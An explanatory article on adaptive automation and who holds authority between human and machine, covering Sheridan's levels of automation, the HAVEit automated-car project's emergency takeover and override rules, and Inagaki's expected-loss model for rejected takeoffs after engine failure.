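# How automation takes control when a sudden situation outpaces the human

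## Levels of automation and the right to change them

Many machines do part of a person's job and leave the rest to the person, and in some the split can change during the job. Engineers call this adaptive automation. Usually the person makes the change by pressing a button or taking hold of a control. Sometimes the machine itself takes on more of the work because the person in charge cannot act in time.

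A driver is looking away from the road when the car ahead brakes hard, and only braking within about one second will prevent a crash. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use a distracted driver like this to ask whether the car's computer should only sound a warning or should apply the brakes itself. One second may not be enough for the driver to hear a warning, understand it and move a foot. But if the computer brakes unasked, it makes a decision that most people would say belongs to the driver.

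### The ten-level scale

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and decides. The usual scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Sheridan later simplified the scale, and *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces the simplified version, which runs roughly as follows.

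| Level | What the computer does | Does it need approval to act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The person chooses and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The person chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The person chooses and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | Yes |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | No |
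| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | No |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | No |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges a report useful | No |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No |

The important boundary is between levels 5 and 6, because a machine at level 6 acts if the person does nothing, while one at level 5 does not. The difference is small for someone who is alert and has time to spare, but if the person is asleep, only the level 6 machine will act.

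Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close, and pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki puts the system at level 4 because pilots may disregard its advice and it cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. A single number can mislead, because a machine may do much of one part of a job and little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore proposed in 2000 to rate four things separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A US National Research Council committee on air traffic control used the same division. It favoured a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, but wanted human controllers to keep making most decisions.

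What a step on the scale is worth in seconds shows up in a simulation by Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*. Two cars travel at 100 km/h, the rear one under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front. The front car then brakes too hard for the cruise control's ordinary braking to cope. In the level 4 design the rear car only sounds an alert. In the level 6 design it sounds the alert, waits two seconds for the driver and then brakes by itself. The team also added a level 6.5, at which the car brakes at the same moment as it sounds the alert. (A level 7 design would brake just as early and explain itself some seconds later, by which time the driver might be wondering what the car was doing. The team left it out of the simulation for that reason.)

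In one typical setting, with an 80-metre gap, there were 1,300 collisions in 5,000 runs with the alert alone and none with either automatic design. With a 50-metre gap, there were 1,478 with the alert, 1,280 with level 6 and none with level 6.5. At the shorter distance, the two seconds that level 6 gives the driver before braking removed most of the benefit of automatic braking.

The zeros deserve some suspicion because the model has no false alarms or missed detections. The drivers are simulated, and their attention fades by a rule that the team assumed. After ten uneventful slowdowns in a row, a driver becomes one step less watchful. When the team changed ten to twenty, the alert alone left 19 collisions at 50 metres, compared with 1,280 at level 6 with drivers who relaxed sooner. This suggests that a higher level of automation can be less safe than a lower one if people relax because they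 expect the machine to step in.

### Sharing, trading and the direction of a shift

A person and a machine share control when both work on the same function at the same time. Power steering adds its force to the driver's. A lane-keeping system turns the wheel slightly to spare the driver effort. With cruise control on, the driver steers and the car manages its speed.

The human and the automation trade control when one of them does the whole function for a while and then the other takes over. Inagaki (2018), in *権限共有と権限委譲*, a Japanese text on the sharing and trading of authority, gives an example. A driver following another car under adaptive cruise control notices a car in the next lane that seems about to cut in. The driver switches the system off, lets the car in and switches the system on again. The driver and the system have traded control of speed twice, both times by the driver's choice.

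While cruise control is on, it has control authority over speed, meaning permission to carry out a given share of the control. Only the driver has control change authority, which is permission to alter how human and machine divide the control. A system can have much of one and little of the other. An autopilot may fly an aircraft for ten hours but have no power to switch itself on. An automatic emergency brake may do nothing for years and then take over the braking without the driver's approval.

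An upward shift is a change to a higher level of automation, which gives the machine more control, and a downward shift is a change to a lower level, which gives the human more control. "Handing control downward" therefore means that the human takes control back, although it can sound as if the human were passing a job to a subordinate.

A driver who cancels cruise control shifts the level of automation downward, and a car that brakes for a distracted driver shifts it upward. In principle, either the driver or the automation could start a shift in either direction, so a description of a system has to specify who may start each one. In an emergency, the HAVEit research car, the subject of the next section, lets the automation raise the level, while the driver keeps the right to lower it.

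### The principle that the human keeps final authority

Aviation had a well-established answer to who should hold these permissions, called human-centred automation. Its best-known statement comes from Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, who defined it as automation designed to cooperate with its human operators towards explicit goals. The National Academies later quoted his definition.

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, described a mixed safety record. Airliners had carried ground proximity warnings since 1975, and crashes in which a crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground had fallen sharply. These systems left the escape manoeuvre to the pilots. But in a newer group of accidents and incidents, crew and automation had worked badly together. The automation on an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore was working as designed,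 but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked that their aircraft were set up for takeoff, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them failed. Billings suspected that years of reliable warnings had led crews to rely on what was meant to be a backup.

Inagaki, citing Billings and the human factors researcher David Woods, states the principle as two requirements. The human must keep final authority, meaning the right to prevail when human and machine disagree, and only the human may decide how and when to redistribute the work. A design can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a car that brakes on its own but lets the driver cancel the braking leaves final authority with the driver, but it redistributes the work without the driver having decided that it should.

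Inagaki reads the principle strictly. The human has final authority up to level 5, and designs at level 6 or above violate the principle. At level 6 the human still has a veto, but only for a limited time, and in a sudden situation the person may not be able to use it in time.

The main argument for the principle is that people generally hold the operator responsible for safety, so it seems right that the operator should be in command. Inagaki and Sheridan accept this link between responsibility and authority but think it also counts against a strict reading of the principle. If an event left the operator almost no time to decide and act, they argue, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely because the designers had given the operator all the authority. On their view, whether the human should have final authority depends on the context, and in some contexts safety requires the machine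 to start the change.

### Rouse's objection

The engineer William Rouse had made the underlying point in 1988. He had worked on adaptive automation since it began in 1974, in a US Air Force-sponsored project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The researchers kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. That led them to ask who should do what, and when.

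Rouse, quoted by Inagaki, argues that getting help from an aid takes attention, because a person has to notice the need, choose the kind of help, give the instruction and check the result. When help is most needed, people "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Someone with enough attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably have done the task with little or no help. Rouse concluded that in some cases the aid, rather than the overloaded human, will have to start the change.

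The argument seems right, but it establishes only that the human may be unable to ask for automation, not that the machine will judge well. Inagaki points out that sensors, software and data all fail sometimes, and that an operator who knows this may have to monitor the machine on top of the original task, which adds to the workload the machine was meant to reduce. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) find that requesting automation adds work when operators may already have too much, and that they sometimes decide not to bother. Changes that nobody requested avoid that extra work, but they can distract or disorient the operator, and performance may drop for a while.

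Laboratory experiments from the early 1990s, summarised by Inagaki, fit this picture fairly well. Participants typically had to do several tasks at once, such as tracking a target, monitoring a system and managing resources. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to automate the tracking. Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the choice. But Harris and colleagues found that leaving the choice to the human could be less beneficial when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, and in another experiment tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. People therefore chose well in ordinary conditions but less well in the ones Rouse had in mind. These were simulated tasks with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence of how large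 the effect would be in a real cockpit.

### How a machine can tell that help is due

If the machine is to change the level of automation itself, its designers have to give it a rule for when to do so. Inagaki sorts these rules into three types.

Under the simplest rule, the machine takes over a function when a critical event occurs that the designers defined in advance. The machine only has to detect the event, so the designers don't need a theory of the operator's mental state. But the same event may overwhelm one operator and hardly trouble another, and the machine takes over either way. The rule also doesn't help an operator who is struggling for a reason the designers didn't list.

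Another approach is for the machine to track the person's task performance, or bodily signs such as heart rate and pupil size, and step in when a reading crosses a threshold. This tailors the help to the individual, which an event rule cannot do. But some people will not welcome constant monitoring, the sensors may be costly or may react to passing fluctuations, and the machine can detect a drop in performance only after it has happened. O'Hara and Higgins add that if performance hovers around the threshold, the automation may switch on and off every few seconds, and bodily signs can rise and fall even faster. Scallen, Hancock and Duley tested tracking tasks that alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

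An automated system can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate measurement. Inagaki and colleagues describe a case from road trials on an expressway near Tokyo. Inagaki was playing the part of a very tense driver, gripping the wheel of a car with lane-keeping support. The car gave a spoken message that he did not catch. Some time later, he expected the car to steer through a gentle curve, but it went straight on across the lane boundary. The computer had inferred from the torque on the steering wheel that he was not active in driving, and had handed the steering back to him. The machine had started a downward shift in the level of automation, and he did not know it had happened.

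A machine can also use a model of the person to estimate their workload from what they are doing and what is coming next. Some models compare the operator's actions with known plans to infer an intention. Others predict that two tasks will interfere because they draw on the same mental resource, such as language. Such models can give advance warning. Kaber and Riley, for example, used worsening performance on a secondary task as an early sign that someone would soon need help with the main one. But the models are hard to get right because people differ, and the same person changes over a long shift. A model that fits the average operator may not fit any individual operator, and its mistakes will surprise the person at the controls.

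Designers can combine these rules, and O'Hara and Higgins report that Parasuraman and colleagues think a combination may be more robust than any single trigger. However, the adaptive systems that O'Hara and Higgins had found for nuclear plants by 2020 all waited for an operator's command. The emergency brake that Inagaki and Sheridan analyse combines two rules. The computer first detects an event, the sudden slowing of the car ahead, and then checks whether the driver has begun to brake. The second check is easy because the car's electronics already register the brake pedal, and it keeps the computer from intervening when an attentive driver is already braking.

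## The HAVEit car and the rule that the driver may only lower automation

HAVEit, short for Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport, was a European research project that ran from January 2008 to July 2011. It aimed to reduce accidents caused by inattentive, overstressed or tired drivers, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2011), one of the partners. The car parts supplier Continental led a group of 17 companies and research institutes, and the European Union paid 17 million of the project's 28 million euro cost. The partners demonstrated a common set of automation levels in seven vehicles, according to *The HAVEit project* (Schieben, 2012).

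The partners knew that many drivers would not welcome the help. In CORDIS's *Assisting drivers saving lives*, project coordinator Reiner Hoeger of Continental says that people fear they will no longer be in charge of the vehicle, and that HAVEit gives them a choice.

The driver could choose between three modes. In the assisted mode, the driver steered, and the steering wheel gave a warning if the car was about to leave its lane. In the semi-automated mode, adaptive cruise control managed speed and distance while the driver steered. In the highly automated mode, the car managed speed, distance and steering, but the driver had to stay involved. The car also had a fully automated state for emergencies, which the driver could not select.

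These modes differ in how much of the driving the car does, whereas the ten-level scale also covers whether the machine needs approval. The HAVEit modes come from a simpler idea, the continuous spectrum from fully manual to fully automated control described in *Automation spectrum, inner/outer compatibility and other potentially useful human factors concepts* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008). A position on that spectrum doesn't show whether the machine needs approval, so the designers had to decide separately who could move the car along it.

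Technically, the car could have made many of these changes itself. *Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, 2010) describes a test car that the research institutes built to try out the principles. Its software combined data from laser scanners and cameras and compared eleven possible manoeuvres. Nine combined speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with moving left, moving right or staying in lane. The other two were stopping in the rightmost lane and braking as hard as possible to a standstill. A camera followed the driver's eyes, and the software checked steering and lane keeping for signs of drowsiness or distraction. A mode selection unit used all this to work out which modes were available and which was best.

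In the 2010 description, the unit triggered a mode change whenever another mode would be better. By 2012 the researchers described a much more restricted car, which in most situations could only suggest a change.

### A diagram of ability and authority

Frank Flemisch, who had led DLR's research on system ergonomics, and his colleagues published the reasoning behind these restrictions in 2012. One of their models was a rider and a horse. The rider normally has more authority, but in an emergency the horse may react before the rider has noticed any danger.

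The framework has four parts. Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, so an excellent driver with half a second to react may lack the ability to prevent a crash. Authority is what someone or something is allowed to do, including control authority and control change authority. Control is influencing a situation so that it develops as one prefers. Responsibility is a duty that others assign beforehand and may hold someone to account for afterwards.

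The researchers proposed that these should stand in a fixed order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The first half is a matter of fairness, because nobody should have to answer for something they weren't allowed to control. The second is there because it would be unwise to let someone control what they cannot handle. The researchers called a design consistent if it respected these limits and gave more of the responsibility to whoever did more of the controlling. A machine's share of the responsibility falls to the people and organisations behind it.

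To check a design against these limits, they drew a diagram that starts with a horizontal scale. The human does all the driving at the left end and the machine does all of it at the right end. At every point in between, their shares add up to 100 per cent. The human's bars go above the scale and the machine's go below it.

A long bar marks ability, the range of splits that the human or the machine can handle. In one example, the machine needs the human to do at least 20 per cent. In another, the conditions are too hard for the human alone, and only splits that give the machine 60 to 80 per cent will work. Short bars mark control authority and appear only at the levels the designers have built in. The level in use has a solid outline, and the others have dashed outlines.

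Arrows mark control change authority. A solid arrow means permission to move the split in that direction, and a dashed arrow means permission only to propose the move. The letter C marks the intended split of control, and R marks the split of responsibility.

For an ordinary motorway drive in HAVEit, both ability bars cover the whole scale. The driver has solid arrows in both directions and can choose any of the three modes, while the car has only a dashed arrow. If a sensor deteriorates, the car's ability bar shrinks and the highly automated mode becomes unavailable, but the driver can still switch between the other two.

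When something happens too suddenly for the human to react, only the machine can handle the situation, and the diagram changes. The machine now has a solid arrow pointing right, towards more automation, and the human has one pointing left, towards less. The machine can therefore increase automation without asking, while the human can only reduce it. Flemisch and his colleagues put this forward as an option for designers, not as a rule for every machine.

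### When the car could act on its own

HAVEit gave the car this permission in two situations. In one, an emergency required faster braking than the driver could manage. In the other, the driver did not respond to a takeover request (a call to resume driving) even after the alarms had escalated, so the car could raise the level of automation and stop.

| Situation | What the car could do | What the driver could do |
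|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Propose another mode | Choose any available mode |
| Conditions the automation cannot handle | Start a shift towards the driver | Take over |
| Drowsy or distracted driver | Start a shift towards the driver | Take over |
| Emergency braking | Shift upward | Take control back |
| No response to escalating alarms | Shift upward and stop safely | Take control back |

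In the third row, the car tries to give a drowsy driver more of the driving, even though the driver's ability has just gone down. The researchers put this down to "responsibility issues". The driver was still responsible for the car, so the car first tried to wake the driver and get them involved again, and took over only if that failed.

The stop at the end is a minimal risk manoeuvre (called a minimum risk manoeuvre in the HAVEit papers), which the car makes automatically when nobody takes over. According to Schieben, the car first uses sound and visual alarms, then checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether the driver is paying attention. If the driver still does not react, the car brings itself to a safe stop and stays there until the driver takes over.

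### Interlocked transitions

A shift in either direction can go wrong if the driver's belief about who is driving doesn't match the software's setting. If the driver believes the car is steering but the software leaves it to the driver, too little steering gets done. Flemisch and his colleagues call this a control deficit. Suppose the driver supplies 30 per cent of the control that the road requires and the car supplies 20 per cent. Half the required control is then missing, and the car may drift off the road even though no part has failed.

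The opposite is a control surplus, in which the driver and the automation both act as if in charge. The driver may feel the wheel push back during a turn. The researchers thought this mainly annoyed drivers and made them less willing to accept the system, and that clearly shifting control towards the driver would resolve it fairly easily. They considered a deficit more dangerous and in need of extra safeguards. That is reasonable for ordinary driving, but a surplus can also be dangerous in an emergency, because the driver may be steering towards something the automation is steering away from.

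HAVEit guarded against a deficit with the interlocked transition, which builds on the interaction schemes in *How to interact with a highly automated vehicle* (Schieben, Temme and colleagues, 2011). The side that starts a handover treats it as complete only when there is clear evidence that the other side has registered it. Schieben's slides compare this to a handshake. When the car hands over to the driver, it keeps driving until it detects hands on the steering wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower automation level.

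Near Tokyo, Inagaki's car handed the steering back to him without his knowing it. An interlocked car would have kept steering until it had a sign that he was ready. But he was gripping the wheel at the time, so he would have passed a check for hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel is good evidence that a driver is awake, but weaker evidence that he knows whether he or the car is steering.

An emergency upward shift cannot wait for a handshake of this kind. The car takes over because the driver is too slow to respond, so it has to act before the driver understands what is happening. For at least a moment, the driver will be wrong about who is in control.

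### What drivers did in the simulators

The designers began testing before they had working automation. They used what they called the theatre technique, in which a researcher played the part of the car, with a steering wheel and accelerator mechanically linked to the driver's. The researcher and driver could see each other and worked through different situations together. The team then implemented the chosen behaviour in software.

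In 2010, Flemisch and colleagues reported the first experiment on transitions. Sixteen people drove a 50-minute course on a simulated two-lane motorway, eight manually and eight in the highly automated mode. Most of the time they followed another vehicle. Now and then the road or traffic changed in a way the automation could not handle, and the drivers in the automated group had to take over.

They generally managed this without difficulty, and quickly when they knew the system's limits and could see the problem coming. They were slower than people who drove manually throughout when something happened suddenly and the automation failed to detect it. No takeover caused a critical situation, and afterwards they drove about as well as the manual group. The automated group had only eight people, so the experiment could easily have missed a rare but serious failure.

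The drivers found the system comfortable and easy to understand, but they complained they still had to pay attention. Some said they would rather drive than sit watching for the moment when they had to take over, and they knew they might become drowsy. Some never noticed the visual display, and drivers considered the sounds more necessary. The researchers concluded that this version either automated too much or was not reliable enough for the amount it automated.

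A second study, *What happens when I push the accelerator pedal?* (Schieben, Flemisch and colleagues, 2011), looked at shifts that the driver starts. People drove four HAVEit prototypes in a simulator and answered questions after 15 minutes. They expected a prototype's higher modes to react to the pedals and the wheel in the same way as its lower modes. Some designs were harder to understand than others, but most people ended up understanding them correctly, even where the car had not done what they expected.

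Flemisch and his colleagues also reported, without figures, that drowsy or distracted drivers understood and accepted the shifts the car started. All these results concern shifts towards the driver or shifts the driver chose. They provide no evidence on whether a driver who has just lost control to an emergency manoeuvre will sensibly use the right to take it back.

### Whether the driver should keep the right to take over

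In an emergency, the driver can lower the level of automation but not raise it. Flemisch and his colleagues stated both rules but gave very little argument for either.

The ban on raising the automation level makes little practical difference in HAVEit, because the car is already fully automated after an emergency shift. The ban would matter more in a machine that moved up one level at a time, where a driver who felt faint might well want more automation than the machine had supplied. Pressing a button to request it takes much less ability than driving, so the researchers' principle seems to give no reason to forbid the request.

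The driver's right to lower the level is harder to defend on the researchers' principle that authority should not exceed ability, since a driver who cannot handle the situation should then have no authority to take it over. The researchers kept the right because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the automation, meaning cancel or outweigh what it was doing. They described the result as an inconsistency that they had consciously accepted. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* that the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic obliged every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times.

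The law explains why the HAVEit car lets the driver override it, but does not show that this makes the car safer. A driver who is fast asleep will not override the car, so being able to does no harm. The danger is a driver who wakes or looks up halfway through the manoeuvre and grabs the wheel in fright. HAVEit treated hands on the wheel, force or a button press as signs of a takeover, and the first two could come from a startled driver as easily as from one who had decided to take over. The car might then return control to a driver who had been too slow to react a second earlier.

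Two later simulator experiments at RWTH Aachen University, where Flemisch now works, suggest how often people can respond and still fail. After 15 minutes of automated driving at 130 km/h, a broken-down car appeared in the driver's lane while fast traffic filled the lane to the left. Drivers could brake hard or move to the free lane on the right. In the first experiment, 17 of the 25 people with nothing else to do took over safely, compared with 7 of the 25 who had been offered a game of Tetris. In the second, the figures were 14 of 17 and 9 of 21. The drivers who failed were awake and had received a takeover request. However, the researchers designed the situation to be hard enough for about half the drivers to fail, so these are not failure rates for real roads.

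There are also good reasons to let the driver keep the right to override the car. The car's software estimates whether the driver is able to act, and that estimate may be wrong. The car may brake for an obstacle that does not exist, or the driver may have seen a cyclist that the sensors missed. If the driver cannot override the car, nobody inside it can correct the mistake. The driver's ability to act also changes quickly. A driver who had no time to brake may be able to steer three seconds later, so a ban on overriding that lasted for the whole manoeuvre would continue after it was no longer needed.

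If the designers remove the right to override, the driver's authority no longer exceeds their ability. But if the law still holds the driver responsible for the crash, their responsibility now exceeds their authority, which breaks the other half of the rule. Removing the right would therefore replace one inconsistency with another, unless the manufacturer took responsibility for as long as the driver was shut out.

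Even that may be too simple, because people can be responsible for becoming unable to act. In their 2024 chapter, Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who cannot avoid an accident but who chose to drink knowing they still had to drive home. Someone who sets off exhausted and falls asleep is similar. Responsibility may therefore depend on what a person was able to do earlier, even though the authority to grab the wheel should depend on what they can do now.

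On balance, the arguments support keeping some right to override, mainly because the car can be wrong, but they don't support treating every touch of the wheel as an override. A car could require a more deliberate action during an emergency manoeuvre than in ordinary driving. In 2008, Flemisch and colleagues had already considered another possibility, called arbitration. Driver and automation would negotiate through forces felt on the controls, and if time ran short, a separate part of the software could decide between them. The machine would then make the final decision when time was short, whereas HAVEit left that decision to the driver.

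The 2012 paper's general position is less firm than the design of the HAVEit car. The paper favors leaving final authority with the human as long as this does not put values such as human health too much at risk. An imminent crash seems to be an exception.

### Confidence horizons and later work

Ten years later, members of the same group sketched a design that took the opposite approach. Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch (2022), in *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation*, replace the general idea of ability with two predictions about the road ahead. One is the last point up to which the automation can drive safely, and the other is the first point from which the human could drive safely. If the human's point comes first, the stretch between the two is a safety buffer in which a handover can take place. If the automation's point comes first, neither can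 handle the stretch between them.

In one example, an automated car detects a broken-down vehicle ahead. It first works out whether enough time remains for a handover. If so, it gives a warning in two stages and shows the driver information about the surroundings on the windscreen. If there is too little time, or the driver does not want to take over or seems unlikely to understand the situation soon enough, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and then tells the driver that it prohibits a takeover.

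This design applies the principle that authority should not exceed ability, and removes the right that HAVEit preserved. Herzberger and colleagues presented it as a first application of the concept and did not say how the ban would fit with the law. The design also depends heavily on the car correctly predicting what the driver will be able to do.

The group discussed the idea with 12 people in design workshops. Half of them would never show these predictions to the driver, partly because they found it confusing or uncanny for a car to predict a person's ability. They did want the car to tell them when it was carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre and that they could take over only once it had finished. So, at least in discussion, they did not object to being locked out briefly as long as they knew about it.

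A simulator study with 20 people followed. Six drove a car that sounded a takeover request and immediately switched its automation off. Seven drove one that added emergency braking if they did not respond, and seven drove one that also tracked their gaze and adapted its warnings. Each person drove twice through a motorway scenario with a broken-down car and twice through an intersection scenario with a car coming from the right. The gaze-tracking design did better than the simplest one at the intersection but worse on the motorway. With groups this small, it is hard to tell whether the design or chance was responsible. Drivers could override the emergency braking in both designs, so the study did not test the ban on takeovers.

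The study suggested a better sign of readiness than a hand on the wheel. Drivers who took over successfully tended to look at the road, then grip the wheel, then take a reasonable action, all within a limited time. This pattern fitted 87 per cent of the successful drivers, and a contrasting pattern fitted 95 per cent of the unsuccessful ones. The researchers found the patterns by analysing recordings afterwards. A car would have to recognise them live and early enough to act on them, but the last step in the successful pattern is the driver's action itself.

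The group's 2024 chapter extends the framework from cars to military and other systems that use artificial intelligence. It adds accountability and autonomy, which here means enough freedom from outside influence to make control possible. Flemisch and colleagues hold that only people with enough ability, autonomy and authority should be held accountable for an outcome. They give the "moral crumple zone" as an example of what to avoid. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses this term for a position in which a person takes the blame for a machine they could not really control.

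The most recent work looks at changes over years. *From Human Systems Integration to Human Systems Migration* (Flemisch, Ianniello and colleagues, 2026) introduces MiRoVA, a German research project on how people move between vehicles with different levels of automation. A driver who changes to a simpler car may keep relying on a braking assistant that the new car lacks. Even if the new car has the same level of automation, its cruise control may use a camera instead of radar and behave differently in heavy rain. The project has just begun, and the researchers plan to study these risks with experiments and traffic simulations.

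## Who should decide when an engine fails during takeoff

Flemisch and his colleagues argued from the general principle that authority should not exceed ability. Inagaki used calculation to address a similar question about engine failure during takeoff. If an engine fails while the aircraft is speeding down the runway, the choice is between stopping and taking off on the remaining power. Pilots seldom face this decision and have almost no time to make it, and Inagaki calculated when it should be left to the pilot and when a computer should make it.

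### The decision speed

Every takeoff has a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and the conditions on the day. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. If it fails at or above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

Inagaki explains in his chapter of Borys and Wittenberg's *From Muscles to Music* (2003) that US aviation rules define V1, or "decision speed", as the speed at which the pilot must take the first action to slow the aircraft. The term is slightly misleading because a pilot who is still deciding at V1 may already be too late to stop on the runway. V1 is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can continue the takeoff without the failed engine and still reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway.

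Inagaki lists four things the pilot must do within one or two seconds: notice the warning, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles of all the engines. Near V1, the aircraft covers about 250 feet per second. Inagaki points out that one or two seconds is about enough for a practised, almost automatic action, but the task requires the pilot to apply rules or reason about the situation.

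The rule is simple but can be hard to apply. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and a warning light can come on when nothing is wrong. An engine fire is especially difficult because, if the crew takes off and cannot put it out, the result may be worse than running off the end of the runway. Stopping above V1 could conceivably be the better choice in that case.

According to Inagaki's paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), pilots reject about one takeoff in 3,000, and about one rejected takeoff in 1,000 ends in an overrun, or one overrun in three million takeoffs. In 58 per cent of these accidents and incidents, the pilot had rejected the takeoff above V1. Continuing the takeoff, or stopping with the correct technique, could have avoided 80 per cent of the accidents. The figures are decades old, but they suggest that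 the usual mistake was to stop too late.

In June 1996, a DC-10 had an accident during a rejected takeoff at Fukuoka, Japan. Inagaki wrote afterwards that it was unrealistic to assume sensors and computers never fail, but also too harsh to expect pilots to always decide correctly in an instant whether to reject a takeoff. He thought the debate had wrongly treated full automation and full human control as the only options.

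### Inagaki's model

Inagaki (1995) had already argued in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* that large, complex systems should not have a fixed rule about who is in control. The takeoff model, which Inagaki published in a journal in 2000, applies this idea to a single decision. Inagaki (2005) sets out the model's notation in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*.

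The model starts when a warning of engine failure sounds. The warning is either correct (C) or false (F). The pilot judges it correct ("c"), judges it false ("f") or hesitates ("h"), unable to tell which. Inagaki adds hesitation to the usual scheme of hits, misses and false alarms.

A pilot who hesitates must still act, and Inagaki considers two policies for this case. Under the trustful policy, the pilot assumes that the engine has failed, while under the distrustful policy, the pilot assumes that it is working.

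A wrong or late decision has a cost, Z, which depends on what goes wrong:

- The pilot takes off when stopping was right, and then has to dump fuel and make an emergency landing.
- The pilot stops when nothing was wrong.
- The pilot stops too late and the aircraft overruns the runway.

Inagaki compares the expected loss, meaning the average cost per warning:

L = E[Z | engine failure alert]

For a pilot, a simplified version of the calculation is:

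L = P(C) × Σ P(r | C) × Z(C, r) + P(F) × Σ P(r | F) × Z(F, r)

Here r is the pilot's reading of the warning ("c", "f" or "h"), and Σ adds up the results for all three readings. P(C) and P(F) are the chances that a warning that has sounded is correct or false. Z(C, r) and Z(F, r) measure how bad the consequences of the pilot's response are in each case. Delay affects these values because a stop that begins after V1 can be far worse than one that begins before it.

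Inagaki calculates L for an automated system, a trustful pilot and a distrustful pilot. How the three values rank depends on when the warning sounds.

| When the warning sounds | Who can start to stop by V1 | Order of expected losses | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and computer | Distrustful ≤ trustful ≤ computer | Pilot |
| Below but near V1 | Computer, and a pilot who does not hesitate | Distrustful ≤ trustful, computer varies | Depends on the situation |
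| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Distrustful ≤ trustful, computer varies | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, and later still | Nobody | Computer ≤ distrustful ≤ trustful | Computer |

Far below V1, the computer's faster reaction is no advantage because the pilot has time to stop too. The pilot may also recognise some false warnings.

Hesitation becomes dangerous closer to V1, because a trustful pilot who hesitates and then decides to stop may not begin braking until after V1. A distrustful pilot who hesitates continues the takeoff. Pilots call this being "go-minded", and Inagaki found that it makes takeoffs safer in the two middle cases.

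If it is too late to begin stopping by V1, the aircraft should continue the takeoff whether or not the warning is correct. The pilot no longer needs to know what is wrong with the engine, but may not realise this, because the engine failed before V1 and the rule for such a failure is to stop.

In this last case, Inagaki gives the computer authority only to continue the takeoff. He thought no pilot would accept a computer that stopped the aircraft while the pilot was trying to take off. The computer therefore prevents one mistake, a stop that begins too late.

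He calls the general arrangement situation-adaptive autonomy. The level of automation changes with the situation, and the computer may act without an order when safety requires it.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an engine warning sounds on 1,000 takeoffs, and is correct on 700 and false on 300. Of the 700 correct warnings, pilots judge 620 correct and 20 false, and hesitate over 60. Of the 300 false warnings, they judge 80 correct and 130 false, and hesitate over 90. Suppose also that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, an overrun does 100, and taking off with a failed engine when there was time to stop does 1.

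Suppose first that every warning sounds far below V1. A computer that stops at every warning makes 300 needless stops, for a total loss of 300. Trustful pilots make 170 needless stops and take off with a failed engine 20 times, for a total loss of 190. Distrustful pilots make only 80 needless stops but take off with a failed engine 80 times, for a total loss of 160. Inagaki's results rank the three in the same order.

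If the same warnings sound too late for anyone to stop on the runway, the computer continues every time and causes no avoidable harm. Two per cent of the pilots who treat the warning as correct don't realise that it is too late, so they try to stop. Distrustful pilots treat 700 warnings as correct and have 14 overruns, while trustful pilots treat 850 as correct and have 17.

| Invented case | Computer | Trustful pilots | Distrustful pilots |
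|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1, takeoff with a failed engine costs 1 | 300 | 190 | 160 |
| Far below V1, takeoff with a failed engine costs 20 | 300 | 570 | 1,680 |
| Too late to stop | 0 | 1,700 | 1,400 |

Only one number is different in the middle row, how bad it is to take off with a failed engine, and the order reverses. In this example, distrust is better than trust far below V1 only if such a takeoff is less than 1.5 times as bad as a needless stop. That seems doubtful, because V1 is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can safely continue after losing an engine. A pilot who ignores a correct warning far below V1 may not be able to take off safely.

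The conclusion about late warnings is much more robust because it assumes only that continuing the takeoff is safer than an overrun and that pilots sometimes stop when they should continue. An engine fire or serious damage to the aircraft could make the first assumption false.

### A better warning or a computer that takes over

If pilots misinterpret the warning, one remedy is to change it and leave the decision to them. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to combine the message with the speed. Inagaki proposed that the display should instead tell the pilot to go or to abort. In his model, this makes the pilot as good as the computer when it is too late to stop. It doesn't fully solve the problem when only the computer is quick enough to begin the stop by V1.

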